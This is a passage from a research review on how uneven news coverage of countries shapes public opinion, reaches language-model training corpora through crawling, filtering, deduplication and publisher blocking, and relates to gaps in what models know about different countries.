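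Most countries, however, got about as much attention as their landslides would suggest. With recorded landslides as the benchmark, this was true of 85% of developing countries and 53% of developed ones, and most of the other developed countries got more attention than expected. Africa's share falls between the two benchmarks. The German press seems to favour its neighbours heavily, but these data don't show that it neglects African landslides.

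### The argument over Africa

Critics have long accused Western media of showing Africa mainly through war, hunger and disease, which they often call Afro-pessimism. Nothias (2012), in *Definition and scope of Afro-pessimism*, describes the term broadly as pessimism about the continent's ability to overcome problems of poverty, health, development and government. According to *Shaping the perception of African conflicts through framing* (2018), studies of how journalists frame events consistently find that international media represent African conflicts negatively and stereotypically.

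*The myth of representations of Africa* (Scott, 2017) reviewed all the empirical research published between 1990 and 2014 on how American and British media portray Africa. This research concentrated on a small number of countries, events and media, and rarely covered North Africa, French-speaking Africa, radio, non-elite media or anything other than news. Scott concluded that nobody could generalise from it, and that the widespread belief that we know how these media represent Africa is a "myth". He partly blamed researchers for misinterpreting evidence and for citation habits that kept the belief going.

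In *Beyond Afro-pessimism*, Nothias (2015) found that existing studies had not analysed or explained Afro-pessimism well enough. He examined British and French newspaper coverage of Africa to see how far, if at all, the label fits.

Scott identifies a weakness in the evidence that coverage of Africa is distinctively negative, though this doesn't show that the coverage is balanced. A study of reporting on African wars will find mostly bad news, but so would a study of reporting on Bosnia or Ukraine. To show that Africa is portrayed more negatively, researchers would need a sample of everything the media publish about African countries and a comparable sample for countries elsewhere with similar events. The portrayal may also have changed. Bleich (2020) describes a rival "Africa Rising" account, in which economic and technological booms led to a shift in coverage, and notes that critics have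 questioned that account too.

The American television data provide one such comparison, though only for disasters. The networks covered 4% of African disasters and 13% of Asian ones, but this difference disappeared once Eisensee and Strömberg accounted for the type and severity of each disaster. Africa has many droughts and food shortages, which rarely get on television wherever they happen. Even after this adjustment, both continents remained far behind Europe, which suggests that the networks have a high threshold for covering disasters in most poor and distant regions, not just in Africa.

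Eisensee and Strömberg recorded only whether a disaster was on the news at all, so their study doesn't settle the argument about Africa's image. A famine that led the news for weeks counts the same as a storm that got one mention. A few heavily covered famines could dominate viewers' idea of the continent even if the networks ignored most of the others.

### From coverage to opinion

Agenda-setting researchers study whether the media influence what the public considers important. In the study that started the field, McCombs and Shaw (1972) asked undecided voters in the 1968 US presidential campaign to name the main issues. The voters' ranking closely matched the emphasis that nine news sources gave those issues. The media seem likely to have this effect with foreign countries too, since most people have little direct experience of them.

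Wanta, Golan and Lee (2004) applied the idea to US broadcast news. They compared the coverage of individual countries with a survey that asked Americans whether each country was vitally important to the United States and how warmly they felt towards it, rated on a "feeling thermometer". As Wanta (2008) reports in *Applying agenda-setting research in an international context*, the more coverage a country got, the more likely respondents were to consider it vitally important. The more negative coverage it got, the more negatively they viewed it. Positive and neutral coverage was unrelated to their views.

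The researchers counted a story as negative only if the country was doing something that threatened US interests or values the United States wanted to protect. By that rule, a report of a government planning to build nuclear weapons would be negative, but a report of a deadly earthquake would not. The link between negative coverage and cold feelings is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because Americans would probably dislike a country that threatened them however the news reported it. We also can't learn from this result what years of disaster reporting do to a country's image.

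Zhang and Meadows (2012), in *International Coverage, Foreign Policy, and National Image*, ran a similar test using 1,382 *New York Times* stories about 15 countries from the first half of 2010 and a survey from that June. Coverage had a correlation of 0.57 with perceived importance, and negative coverage had a correlation of −0.53 with warmth. Positive coverage again had no detectable link to warmth.

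With so few countries, one unusual case can account for much of a correlation. China had more than twice as many stories as any other country and also ranked first for importance. Without China, the first correlation in the published figures falls to about 0.22. Iran had the most negative coverage and the coldest rating, and without it the second correlation weakens to about −0.30. With 14 countries, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

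Another problem with the tone measure is that it partly reflects how much coverage a country got. Zhang and Meadows used percentages because some countries had far more stories than others. But they list Saudi Arabia, with 8 stories in total, as having 0.3% negative coverage, when one negative story out of 8 would be 12.5%. The percentages must therefore be shares of some larger total. Wanta, Golan and Lee had used plain counts of negative stories, which also mix volume and tone.

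All of this evidence is correlational and has other possible explanations. Wars and disputes can affect both news and opinion, and so can politicians. In Zhang and Meadows's data, the countries that the *Times* covered most also appeared most in the president's public papers, with a correlation of 0.81. Editors may also cover a country because readers already care about it.

An experiment can rule these explanations out. Brewer and colleagues measured the attitudes of 199 American students and, about two weeks later, gave each of them two randomly assigned newspaper-style articles. Some read that Libya and Iran sponsored terrorism, or that Mexico and Colombia were US allies in the war on drugs. Others read about terrorism or drugs inside the United States, or about unrelated subjects.

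The articles that named the foreign countries changed the standards students used to judge three of the four. After reading about Mexico and Colombia as allies, students who strongly supported the war on drugs tended to rate them more favourably than students who didn't. Reading about Iran's supposed role in terrorism had the opposite effect on its ratings, and the standards for judging Libya showed no clear change. The domestic stories had no detectable effect on views of any of the countries. Readers seem to have needed a story that explicitly linked a country to an issue before they judged the country by it.

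On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of Libya fell from 0.40 to 0.32 among students who read that it sponsored terrorism. Mexico's rating slipped from 0.61 to 0.56 among those who read that it was an ally. The lack of a rise fits the finding that favourable coverage has little effect, but the researchers did not test these averages directly. The experiment also measured only how students at one university responded immediately after reading two articles, which is very different from following ordinary news for years.

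The evidence that coverage affects what governments do is stronger. Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games as a natural experiment, because their dates have nothing to do with how much help disaster victims need. During the Games, the networks were about 5 percentage points less likely to cover a disaster, and the US government was about 6 points less likely to send relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. The researchers found similar effects when other big stories filled the news.

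They estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points for disasters that networks would cover only on a quiet day. The average effect across all disasters is unlikely to be more than 16 points, since many would get relief, or fail to get it, with or without coverage. These results don't show that viewers changed their minds about the countries, because officials may have been responding to public pressure or may have wanted to be seen helping.

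### Two predictions for language models

If models learn from the news roughly as readers appear to, more coverage of a country should raise its salience, so that a model names it more readily, and more negative coverage should lower its valence.

The prediction about volume is the safer of the two, because pretraining directly trains a base model to assign a higher probability to country names that appear often. It is harder to predict whether the model also picks up the tone of the coverage, partly because its training data may include newspapers from both sides of a dispute. American newspapers may report a missile test as a threat while the testing country's own press reports it as a triumph.

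There is also little reason to expect models to respond more strongly to negative coverage than to positive coverage, as the survey respondents did. Zhang and Meadows suggest that people pay more attention to bad news than to good news and have stronger feelings about it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict flattering and hostile sentences in the same way, so it might respond to favourable coverage more than the survey respondents did.

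Tests of either prediction have the same problem as the surveys, because a model could learn to judge an aggressive government harshly from histories or official reports instead of the news. A convincing test would have to vary the news coverage of a country while keeping the rest of the model's training text about that country the same.

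## How does news coverage get into a model's training text?

News coverage can influence a base model only if it reaches the model's training documents. Researchers can't check this for the most widely used models. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies rarely give details of the data behind commercial models, and that many developers who let anyone download a model still keep its training data private. The evidence on whether coverage reaches training documents comes from open corpora, which are large text collections that anyone can inspect. Most of this evidence consists of counts of what a corpus contains, which don't measure what a model learns from it.

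News is one of many sources of training text. Dolma, for example, is an open corpus of about three trillion tokens of English. Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, supply 81% of it. Computer code supplies 13%, posts on the discussion site Reddit 3% and scientific papers 2%, while old books and Wikipedia together supply well under 1%. Most of the news is in the Common Crawl portion, where it is not labeled as news.

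In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort web pages into 24 formats. News articles made up 9.0% of a cleaned Common Crawl sample of 200 billion tokens, less than product pages (11.5%) or personal blogs (22.9%). Journalism's full share is somewhat higher, because editorials and long features count as a separate format.

### From a news site to a corpus

News gets into training text most directly through crawlers that download pages from news sites. Common Crawl has run a separate news crawl, CC-News, since August 2016, and RoBERTa, an early language model, was trained partly on it. General crawls also pick up news. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a corpus that Google built from one month of Common Crawl in 2019. *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera were among the 25 websites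 with the most text in C4.

News also enters a corpus through copies. Hundreds of newspaper sites can publish the same agency report, and bloggers quote from it, so the corpus can contain the agency's work without any pages from the agency's own site.

News also reaches training text less directly, through Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors generally keep an article only if reliable, independent sources have covered the subject in some depth, and for recent events those sources are usually news reports. A flood that no newspaper covered is therefore unlikely to get an article. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence of how much Wikipedia relies on news. It tested a filter that scores web pages by their resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites. Of 50 types of website, news and media sites were the most likely to get top scores.

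Wikipedia is small, but developers can train a model on it more than once. It makes up 0.14% of the tokens in Dolma, 0.9% of the training mix for an open model described in *K2-V2* (2025), and 3% of the mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. Its gaps also carry over into material built from it. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) found almost no people, places or organisations from Kenya, South Africa or Nigeria in sets of English questions based on Wikipedia articles. Sparse news coverage may contribute to that, and so may a shortage of Wikipedia editors in those countries.

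Finally, news gets into training text through online discussion. Forums and comment sections made up 8.3% of the sample that Wettig and colleagues sorted, though much of that has nothing to do with current events. Discussion can also determine which news pages end up in the training text. About 22% of GPT-3's training mix came from a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so stories that interested them were more likely to be included.

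### Publisher, language and subject

A BBC report in Swahili about Ukraine has a British publisher, an African language and a European subject. Most counts of training text by country measure only one of these, often by proxy.

Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 C4 pages and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although these four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. The real gap is probably smaller, because many websites are hosted abroad, and a Lagos newspaper on an American server counts as American.

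Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, processed all 1.36 billion CC-News articles up to April 2026 and inferred each outlet's home country from its web address, published contact details and lists of news organisations. American outlets had the most articles by a wide margin, and no African country was in the top fifteen. India came fifth, but Greece had over fifty times as many articles per inhabitant. The method could not assign a country to 17% of the articles. Most of these came from outlets that use generic addresses such as ".com" and are missing from the reference lists. Outlets in poorly documented countries may well be overrepresented among them.

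The best source on the mix of languages in training text is FineWeb, a pair of open corpora covering more than a decade of Common Crawl. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of all crawled documents were classified as English, and these went into the first corpus. The second corpus, also called FineWeb2, covers over 1,000 other languages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model trained partly on the second corpus, lists the shares of these languages.

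| What was counted | Corpus | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Server location | C4, 2019 | United States 51% |
| Outlet's home country | CC-News, 2016–2026 | United States 22%, Germany 6%, Italy 4%, France 4%, India 4% |
| Language of news articles | CC-News, 2016–2026 | English 37%, Spanish 10%, Russian 7%, German 6% |
| Language of non-English pages | FineWeb2, 2013–2024 | Russian 13%, Chinese 13%, German 9%, Spanish 9% |

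Standard Arabic makes up only 1.3% of FineWeb2, slightly less than Czech. But a language's share doesn't show which countries the text comes from. Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain, yet its outlets have less than half as many articles in CC-News.

None of these counts measures which countries the text is *about*, but Faisal and colleagues have a method that does. They find the people, places and organisations that a text names, look each one up in the database Wikidata, and link it to a country. Albert Einstein, for example, counts towards both Germany, where he was born, and the United States, where he died. In one Swahili dataset, only about 17% of the names had links to the main Swahili-speaking countries and their neighbours, while the United States and western Europe were overrepresented. In a dataset in Dholuo, a language of Kenya, over 80% of the names had links to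 Kenya. Adding text in a language can therefore add very little about the countries where it is spoken.

Faisal and colleagues applied this to small test datasets, not to pretraining corpora. Subject probably matters most of the three for country salience, since Schwöbel and colleagues found that the probabilities models give to country names closely follow how often their training corpora mention each country.

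### How processing changes a country's share

Developers collect and process web pages in several steps before training, and each step can change the mix of countries. The first is the crawl. CC-News, Common Crawl's news dataset, finds articles through feeds and site maps that news sites publish for machines. This favours outlets that maintain them, and the crawl misses articles behind paywalls. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) compares CC-News with GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world. Only 17% of the web domains in CC-News also appeared in GDELT, and only 7% of GDELT's appeared in CC-News. Coverage figures from a monitoring service may therefore be a poor guide to the news in a training corpus.

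Next, a program identifies each page's language. Dolma's developers kept only pages with an English score of at least 0.5 out of 1, which removed 62% of the data. This step removes local reporting in Amharic or Khmer, regardless of its quality.

Filters can remove English pages too. Lucy and colleagues gathered 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, located them by the places named there, and ran a page from each site through ten filters that developers have used. They tested every filter on the same pages but didn't train models on the results. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but full of local names, which the identifiers mistook for foreign text. C4's developers required an English score of at least 0.99, and both kinds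 of page could easily fall below that.

Multilingual corpora depend even more on these programs. Penedo and colleagues got the best Swahili model by throwing out almost 65% of the pages their program had labelled as Swahili, presumably because many were noise or in another language. For Javanese, Lazzaroni and colleagues found 8,035 news articles with one program and 49,112 with another. A small language's share of a corpus may therefore depend as much on the software as on the language's press.

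Developers then apply quality filters. One widely used set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 31% of the pages from eastern Asia and 26% of those from northern Europe. That lowers eastern Asia's share relative to northern Europe's by about 7%, a small change compared with dropping every language except English. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's filter scores and the size of its economy. But they tested each filter separately, and developers use several in a row, so the losses can add up.

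Other quality filters score pages by their similarity to a reference collection, and the choice of collection can raise or lower the amount of news. Lucy and colleagues set one filter, trained on pages linked from Reddit, to keep the top 10% of pages. It kept 32% of those from news and media sites. Newer filters have the opposite effect, according to Wettig and colleagues:

| Format | Before filtering | After a filter for educational value | After a filter trained mostly on GPT-4 conversations |
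|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Encyclopaedic articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

The sample had two and a half times as much news as encyclopaedic text before filtering, but less news than encyclopaedic text after either filter was applied. More of what a model learns about a country may then come from Wikipedia and similar sites, which pass on news coverage only second-hand.

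Some developers also repeat the highest-scoring pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers sorted pages by topic, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeated the best up to seven times. If a filter underrates a country's journalism, repetition on this scale would shrink that journalism's share of the training text much further, but nobody seems to have tested this by country.

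The last step, deduplication, matters most for agency news. Suppose 300 newspapers print the same agency report, while a reporter in Malawi writes a story that appears on one site. In the raw crawl, the agency report outnumbers the local story 300 to 1. The method used for FineWeb2 groups near-identical pages and keeps one from each group, which makes the ratio 1 to 1. But many copies may be a sign of quality, so some developers give copied pages extra weight afterwards. Under the scheme in *K2-V2*, a page with 101 to 1,000 copies counts eight times, so the agency report gets eight times the weight of the local story. Newspapers that rewrite the report add to that weight, because deduplication may miss their versions.

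Deduplication therefore weakens the agencies' influence on training text, and this extra weighting restores part of it. The share of agency copy in each country's coverage is still unknown. Lazzaroni and colleagues kept duplicates in their collection so that others could measure it.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Since 2023, many publishers have asked AI companies not to collect their pages, mainly through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should avoid. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* notes that compliance is voluntary.

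Large Western outlets block AI training crawlers the most. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, monitors a broader set of publishers. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 41.3% of them block Common Crawl's crawler, a higher share than block any company's crawler.

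Reputable news sites also block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

Figures by country are weaker. In its own 2026 count, Thunderbit, a company that sells web-scraping software, found that 88% of German news sites, 80% of French ones and no Russian ones blocked at least one AI crawler. CC-News contains 74.7 million German articles and 48.1 million Russian ones. As a rough upper limit on the effect, if blocking removed 88% of the German articles and none of the Russian ones, Russian articles would outnumber German ones by more than five to one.

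The actual change is surely much smaller. Blocking one company's crawler doesn't stop Common Crawl from visiting, and a new block doesn't remove pages from earlier crawls, which developers still use. Some publishers have also signed deals with AI companies, and copies of their reports remain on other sites. Blocking should therefore affect what models learn about recent events more than about older ones.

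Outlets in rarely covered countries also opt out. In IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, 21 of 502 publishers use a newer type of instruction that can refuse AI training specifically. Those that refuse include news sites in Bolivia, Cambodia, Suriname and Myanmar. Losing one site matters more for a country with only a few independent news sites than for the United States, where a corpus would still have plenty of other coverage.

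CC-News has shrunk since the blocking began. It peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped noticeably starting in 2023. Lazzaroni and colleagues think the blocking may be responsible, but they didn't check which outlets had blocked the crawler.

### State media from 136 countries

A dataset released in October 2026 shows more clearly how the mix of publishers has changed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) starts from a database of state media, which ranges from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The researchers matched these outlets to 1,183 web addresses and extracted their pages from FineWeb and FineWeb2. The dataset contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, each linked to an outlet, a country and a level of government control. About half are repeats from different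 crawls, which the researchers kept because a model trained on the corpora would be trained on the repeats too.

In 2013, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English. By 2025 they supplied 93%. There were two abrupt shifts:

- In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady.
- In late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

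The exact percentages depend on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues used 2025 labels for every year, and the database's label for the US agency that runs Voice of America changed from independent to controlled that year. With 2022 labels, the rise is still very large, from 33% to 82%.

State media is also a tiny part of English web text. It made up 0.6% of pages at its peak in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. If news is about 9% of web text, as in the sample from Wettig and colleagues, state media would be around 2% of English news. This estimate is rough because it divides a share of pages by a share of tokens. The 93% figure therefore doesn't mean that governments control most of the English news in training data.

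State media is much more prominent in some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 7.8% of Belarusian and 6.8% of Khmer, and controlled outlets provide most of those pages in each language. State media also supplies 6.8% of Māori pages, but all of those come from independent broadcasters. The share is 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text.

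The dataset also lets researchers compare who writes about a disputed place in each language. Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine. In English, they had 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones, and Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99% of the statements on most topics about Crimea. In the countries' own languages, the numbers were much closer, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones. A model that learned about Crimea only from English-language state media would get an overwhelmingly Russian account. Real corpora also contain private newspapers, which probably make the Russian share much smaller.

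The main gap in this dataset is private outlets, which dominate the news in countries such as the United States. India is underrepresented or absent because its state media is mostly radio and television. Counting by outlet can also miss text that governments place elsewhere, and other researchers have found state-scripted text in Chinese-language training data.

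## Do models know less about countries that the news neglects?

When a model's training text is public, researchers can test how that text relates to what the model knows by counting how often a fact appears in it and then asking the model for that fact. The link between news coverage and a model's knowledge is harder to test, and most studies use a country's wealth or region as a stand-in for how much news it gets.

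### How repetition helps recall

Each time a fact appears in pretraining text, the model becomes slightly more likely to predict it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed this process in OLMo 7B, an open model trained on the Dolma dataset. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on copies of the model saved at intervals during training, up to about 1.7 trillion tokens. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the Dolma documents that mention both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris".

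The model was more likely to recall facts that appeared in more training documents. This relationship was weak after 41 billion tokens of training but strong after 125 billion. By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and its chance of recall was 0.93. In English, the model got about 80% of the facts right after 209 billion tokens and improved little after that.

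The logarithm means that ratios matter more than absolute amounts. Suppose that each tenfold increase in documents adds 20 percentage points to the chance of recall:

| Documents containing the fact | Chance of recall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 80% |

With these invented numbers, another 900 documents would add 20 points for a fact that had 100 documents, but less than one point for a fact that already had 10,000. Extra text therefore improves a model's knowledge of a neglected country far more than its knowledge of a famous one. Coverage also has to differ greatly to produce a visible difference in knowledge, since a country with twice as much text as another would be only 6 points ahead.

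Frequency predicts whether a model recalls a single fact less well than the 0.93 suggests, because that figure is based on recall rates averaged over many facts. Liu and colleagues found that, in English, a threshold of 108 documents best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't, classifying 82% of them correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would have been almost as accurate. The model also got roughly 200 facts wrong even though each appeared in at least 108 documents. Some of those documents may, for example, mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital of France.

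Models might also do better on frequently mentioned facts because those facts are easier for some other reason. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by asking models about the same fact in both directions. A later OLMo model agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Across thousands of facts about siblings, marriages, borders and twin towns, models recognised a fact better when the more frequent name came first, though the difference disappeared when both names were very common. The difficulty of the fact can't explain this difference, because the fact is the same in both directions.

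About two thirds of the English names that He and colleagues looked up are rare in Dolma, appearing fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appear more than 100,000 times. A model might therefore confirm that a large German city is twinned with a small town in Malawi, but fail if the question starts with the town.

### Why larger models can close a gap

Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so the straight-line relationship has to level off somewhere. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from very broad to very narrow, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

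$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for the amount of training text. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

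Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it can keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. They acknowledge that the data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Size and frequency add up inside the formula, so a larger model can make up for less text. The invented example below shows the chance of recalling three facts in models of increasing size:

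| Fact | Tiny model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears very often | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| Appears sometimes | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Appears rarely | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Gap between often and rarely | 48 points | 76 points | 48 points | 12 points |

As models get larger, the gap between what they know about well-covered and neglected subjects widens at first and then narrows. A test of easy facts on large models, or of hard facts on tiny ones, could therefore show little difference between countries even if the training text was very uneven. This pattern comes from scholarly references, so it is only a rough guide for countries.

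### Disasters that models remember

Evidence about disasters relates more directly to news coverage. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disasters from 2011 to 2024. They scored each model on whether it matched a description of a disaster to the right place, assigned a higher probability to the true account than to an altered one, and answered factual questions about the event. For two sizes of OLMo 2, they also counted how often the training corpus mentioned each disaster. Both models tended to know more about disasters that were mentioned more often, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.59.

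This is correlational evidence that the training corpus affects what a model knows. The counts cover all kinds of text, so they don't show how much came from news. Text about famous disasters may also be more detailed, which could help a model regardless of the number of mentions.

What models knew about past disasters affected how they read satellite images. On average, 27 models that can process images reported damage in 7.4% of pictures of intact buildings. That rose to 12.6% when the prompt named the place, where a disaster had happened at another time. The effect was larger for disasters that the models knew more about. When the prompt instead named a place with no well-known disaster, the models detected 54.5% of the real damage, down from 68.5%. If models help to direct relief, a place whose past disasters got little attention could also get less relief.

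### Scores by country

For several years, benchmarks have found large gaps between countries in what models know. WorldBench (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested models on the same World Bank statistics for different countries. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), a paper on Portuguese proverbs that reviews earlier benchmarks, error rates were higher for poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa.

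Current models still show such a gap. Afolabi and colleagues put matched questions about Nigerian, British and American statistics to eight models. On the Nigerian questions in English, Grok 4.6 scored highest, at 29%, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each scored 28%. The same three models scored 66 to 79% on the British and American versions. On the separate question sets for all 54 African countries, which include easier questions on culture and politics, Claude Opus 5's scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco.

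Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built *TiEBe*, the benchmark most closely tied to news. They collected notable events in 22 countries from Wikipedia's page for each year and had a language model write questions from the sources cited there, which are usually news articles. The nine models tested did worst on countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the gap with the United States reached 41 percentage points. Many of the events were too recent to be in some models' training data, but even for events before 2023, scores for nine countries were at least 20 points lower than for the United States.

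Accuracy on those earlier events had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of a country's economy, but only 0.15 with its population. If news coverage explains the gaps in accuracy, the correlation with population should probably be stronger, because Grasland found that population raises coverage more than income per person does. But most of the 22 countries were chosen as the most populous in their region, which makes an effect of population hard to detect.

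The questions may also differ in difficulty between countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has 31 English questions on events before 2023, and the United States has 2,222. A longer list is likely to include more minor events, so the American questions could well be harder on average. The benchmark includes only events that Wikipedia lists and that still have a source available online, so it can't measure what models know about events that nobody reported.

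Wealth doesn't explain every ranking. *ListQA* (2026), which tested whether models could list facts taken from Wikipedia, found that they did worst on Africa and Asia but did as well on South America as on Europe and North America. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that no model did equally well on all nine countries tested.

### Missing facts, awkward data and bad translations

A model may be marked wrong because it never learned the fact, but also because the question was unclear, the model declined to answer, or the "correct" answer is doubtful.

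Translation is a particular problem for small languages. TiEBe used a language model to translate its questions, and accuracy in most languages was within 3 points of English. It fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. The tested models may understand these languages poorly, but the translations may also be bad. Refusals can also be mistaken for ignorance. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it declined to answer more often.

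Afolabi and colleagues had a better design for separating language from knowledge. Native speakers wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and then translated them into English. The team then asked the matched questions about all three countries in each of the five languages:

| Country | Average accuracy in English | Drop from English to Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20% | 9 points |
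| United Kingdom and United States | 49–50% | 22–24 points |

In English, the accuracy gap between countries was about 30 points, more than three times the drop from asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead. Switching to Yorùbá lowered accuracy more on the British and American questions because the models knew more of those answers to begin with. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than 2 points, so trouble writing in those languages wasn't the main problem either.

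Knowledge can pass between languages to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo sometimes recalled a fact in a language where it rarely appeared, mainly because it appeared often in English. This worked mostly for facts that involve names. A country with little English coverage would benefit less from this transfer, even if its own press often reported the facts in question.

The choice of official data can also make models seem to know less about some countries. For their 54-country test, Afolabi and colleagues chose one source for each statistic because the available sources disagree, so a model that gave another agency's estimate could be marked wrong. This matters most for countries with few reliable surveys or widely differing estimates. A fairer test would accept any official estimate and record how far off the other answers were.

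The comparison between Nigeria and the two richer countries has different weaknesses. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 draw on a 2024 survey whose final report came out in 2025, so models may not have seen much text about it yet. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on questions from the 2006 census, but there are only three of those. They also used an AI research assistant to find the British and American answers, which the Nigerian team then checked. Figures that an assistant can find easily may be ones that models have already seen often.

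Models also struggle with numerical questions about countries that get plenty of news coverage. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, a benchmark on US counties, where models got 56.8% of narrative questions right but less than 15.5% of numerical ones. The type of question therefore probably explains much of Nigeria's low score. It doesn't explain the gap between Nigeria and the United Kingdom and United States, since the questions were the same for all three countries.

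Afolabi and colleagues go too far when they take the near-equal British and American scores to rule out a country's prominence online as an explanation. Recall should depend on how many documents contain a particular figure, and a country's overall prominence is a poor guide to that. For example, British newspapers may report Britain's birth rate as often as American newspapers report America's. Only a count of the figures in an open corpus could settle the question.

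### Facts that most models know

The gaps are much smaller on basic facts, as Claude Opus 5's scores on African culture and politics suggest. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on the capitals of 218 countries. All but the smallest models, including some from 2019, recalled at least 85% of the capitals when given a simple prompt.

In their main experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues tested how firmly models hold a fact such as a country's capital by contradicting it in the prompt. For example, one prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Of the 31 models, 17 favored the true capital over the false one more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more data may store even rare facts securely,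 or that their word-frequency list may not match Qwen's training data.

A simpler explanation is that accuracy varied too little between countries for frequency to explain much. With the standard wording, Qwen3-14B almost never gave the true capital, and Qwen3-32B did so about 2% of the time. When the prompt instead began its final sentence with "Of course", both models gave the true capital about 95% of the time. The result for these two models is therefore weak evidence about whether the gap between countries has closed. The high accuracy on plain questions is better evidence that it has.

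Models don't always do worst on questions about Africa, even when their accuracy is far from perfect. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the small model LLM-JP-8B got 43% of trivia questions about Africa right and 37% of those about Europe. But trivia questions about Africa may focus on its most famous people and places, which would make them easier.

An older study, *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), found no simple advantage for the United States. It tested 11 multilingual models on everyday customs in the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya by having them fill in blanks, such as the usual colour of a wedding dress or the staple food. Nearly all scored between 30 and 40% for each country. When the researchers removed the country's name from the questions, most models favoured the answers for India over those for the United States. Models usually answered questions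 about a country best in a language other than its own.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what everyone around them knows. Americans have little reason to write that bread is a staple food. In English Wikipedia, "staple food" appeared with "rice" 1,040 times and with "bread" only 33 times. News has a similar bias because editors prefer the unexpected. Heavy coverage of a country may therefore teach a model a lot about the country's elections and scandals but little about ordinary life there.

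The finding has limits. Rice is a staple in several of the five countries, so a model that answers "rice" isn't necessarily drawing on knowledge of India. The models were also small and scored only 2 to 15 points above chance. If the S-shaped curve applies here, gaps between countries would be small for such weak models, whatever their training text contained.

### A test against news coverage

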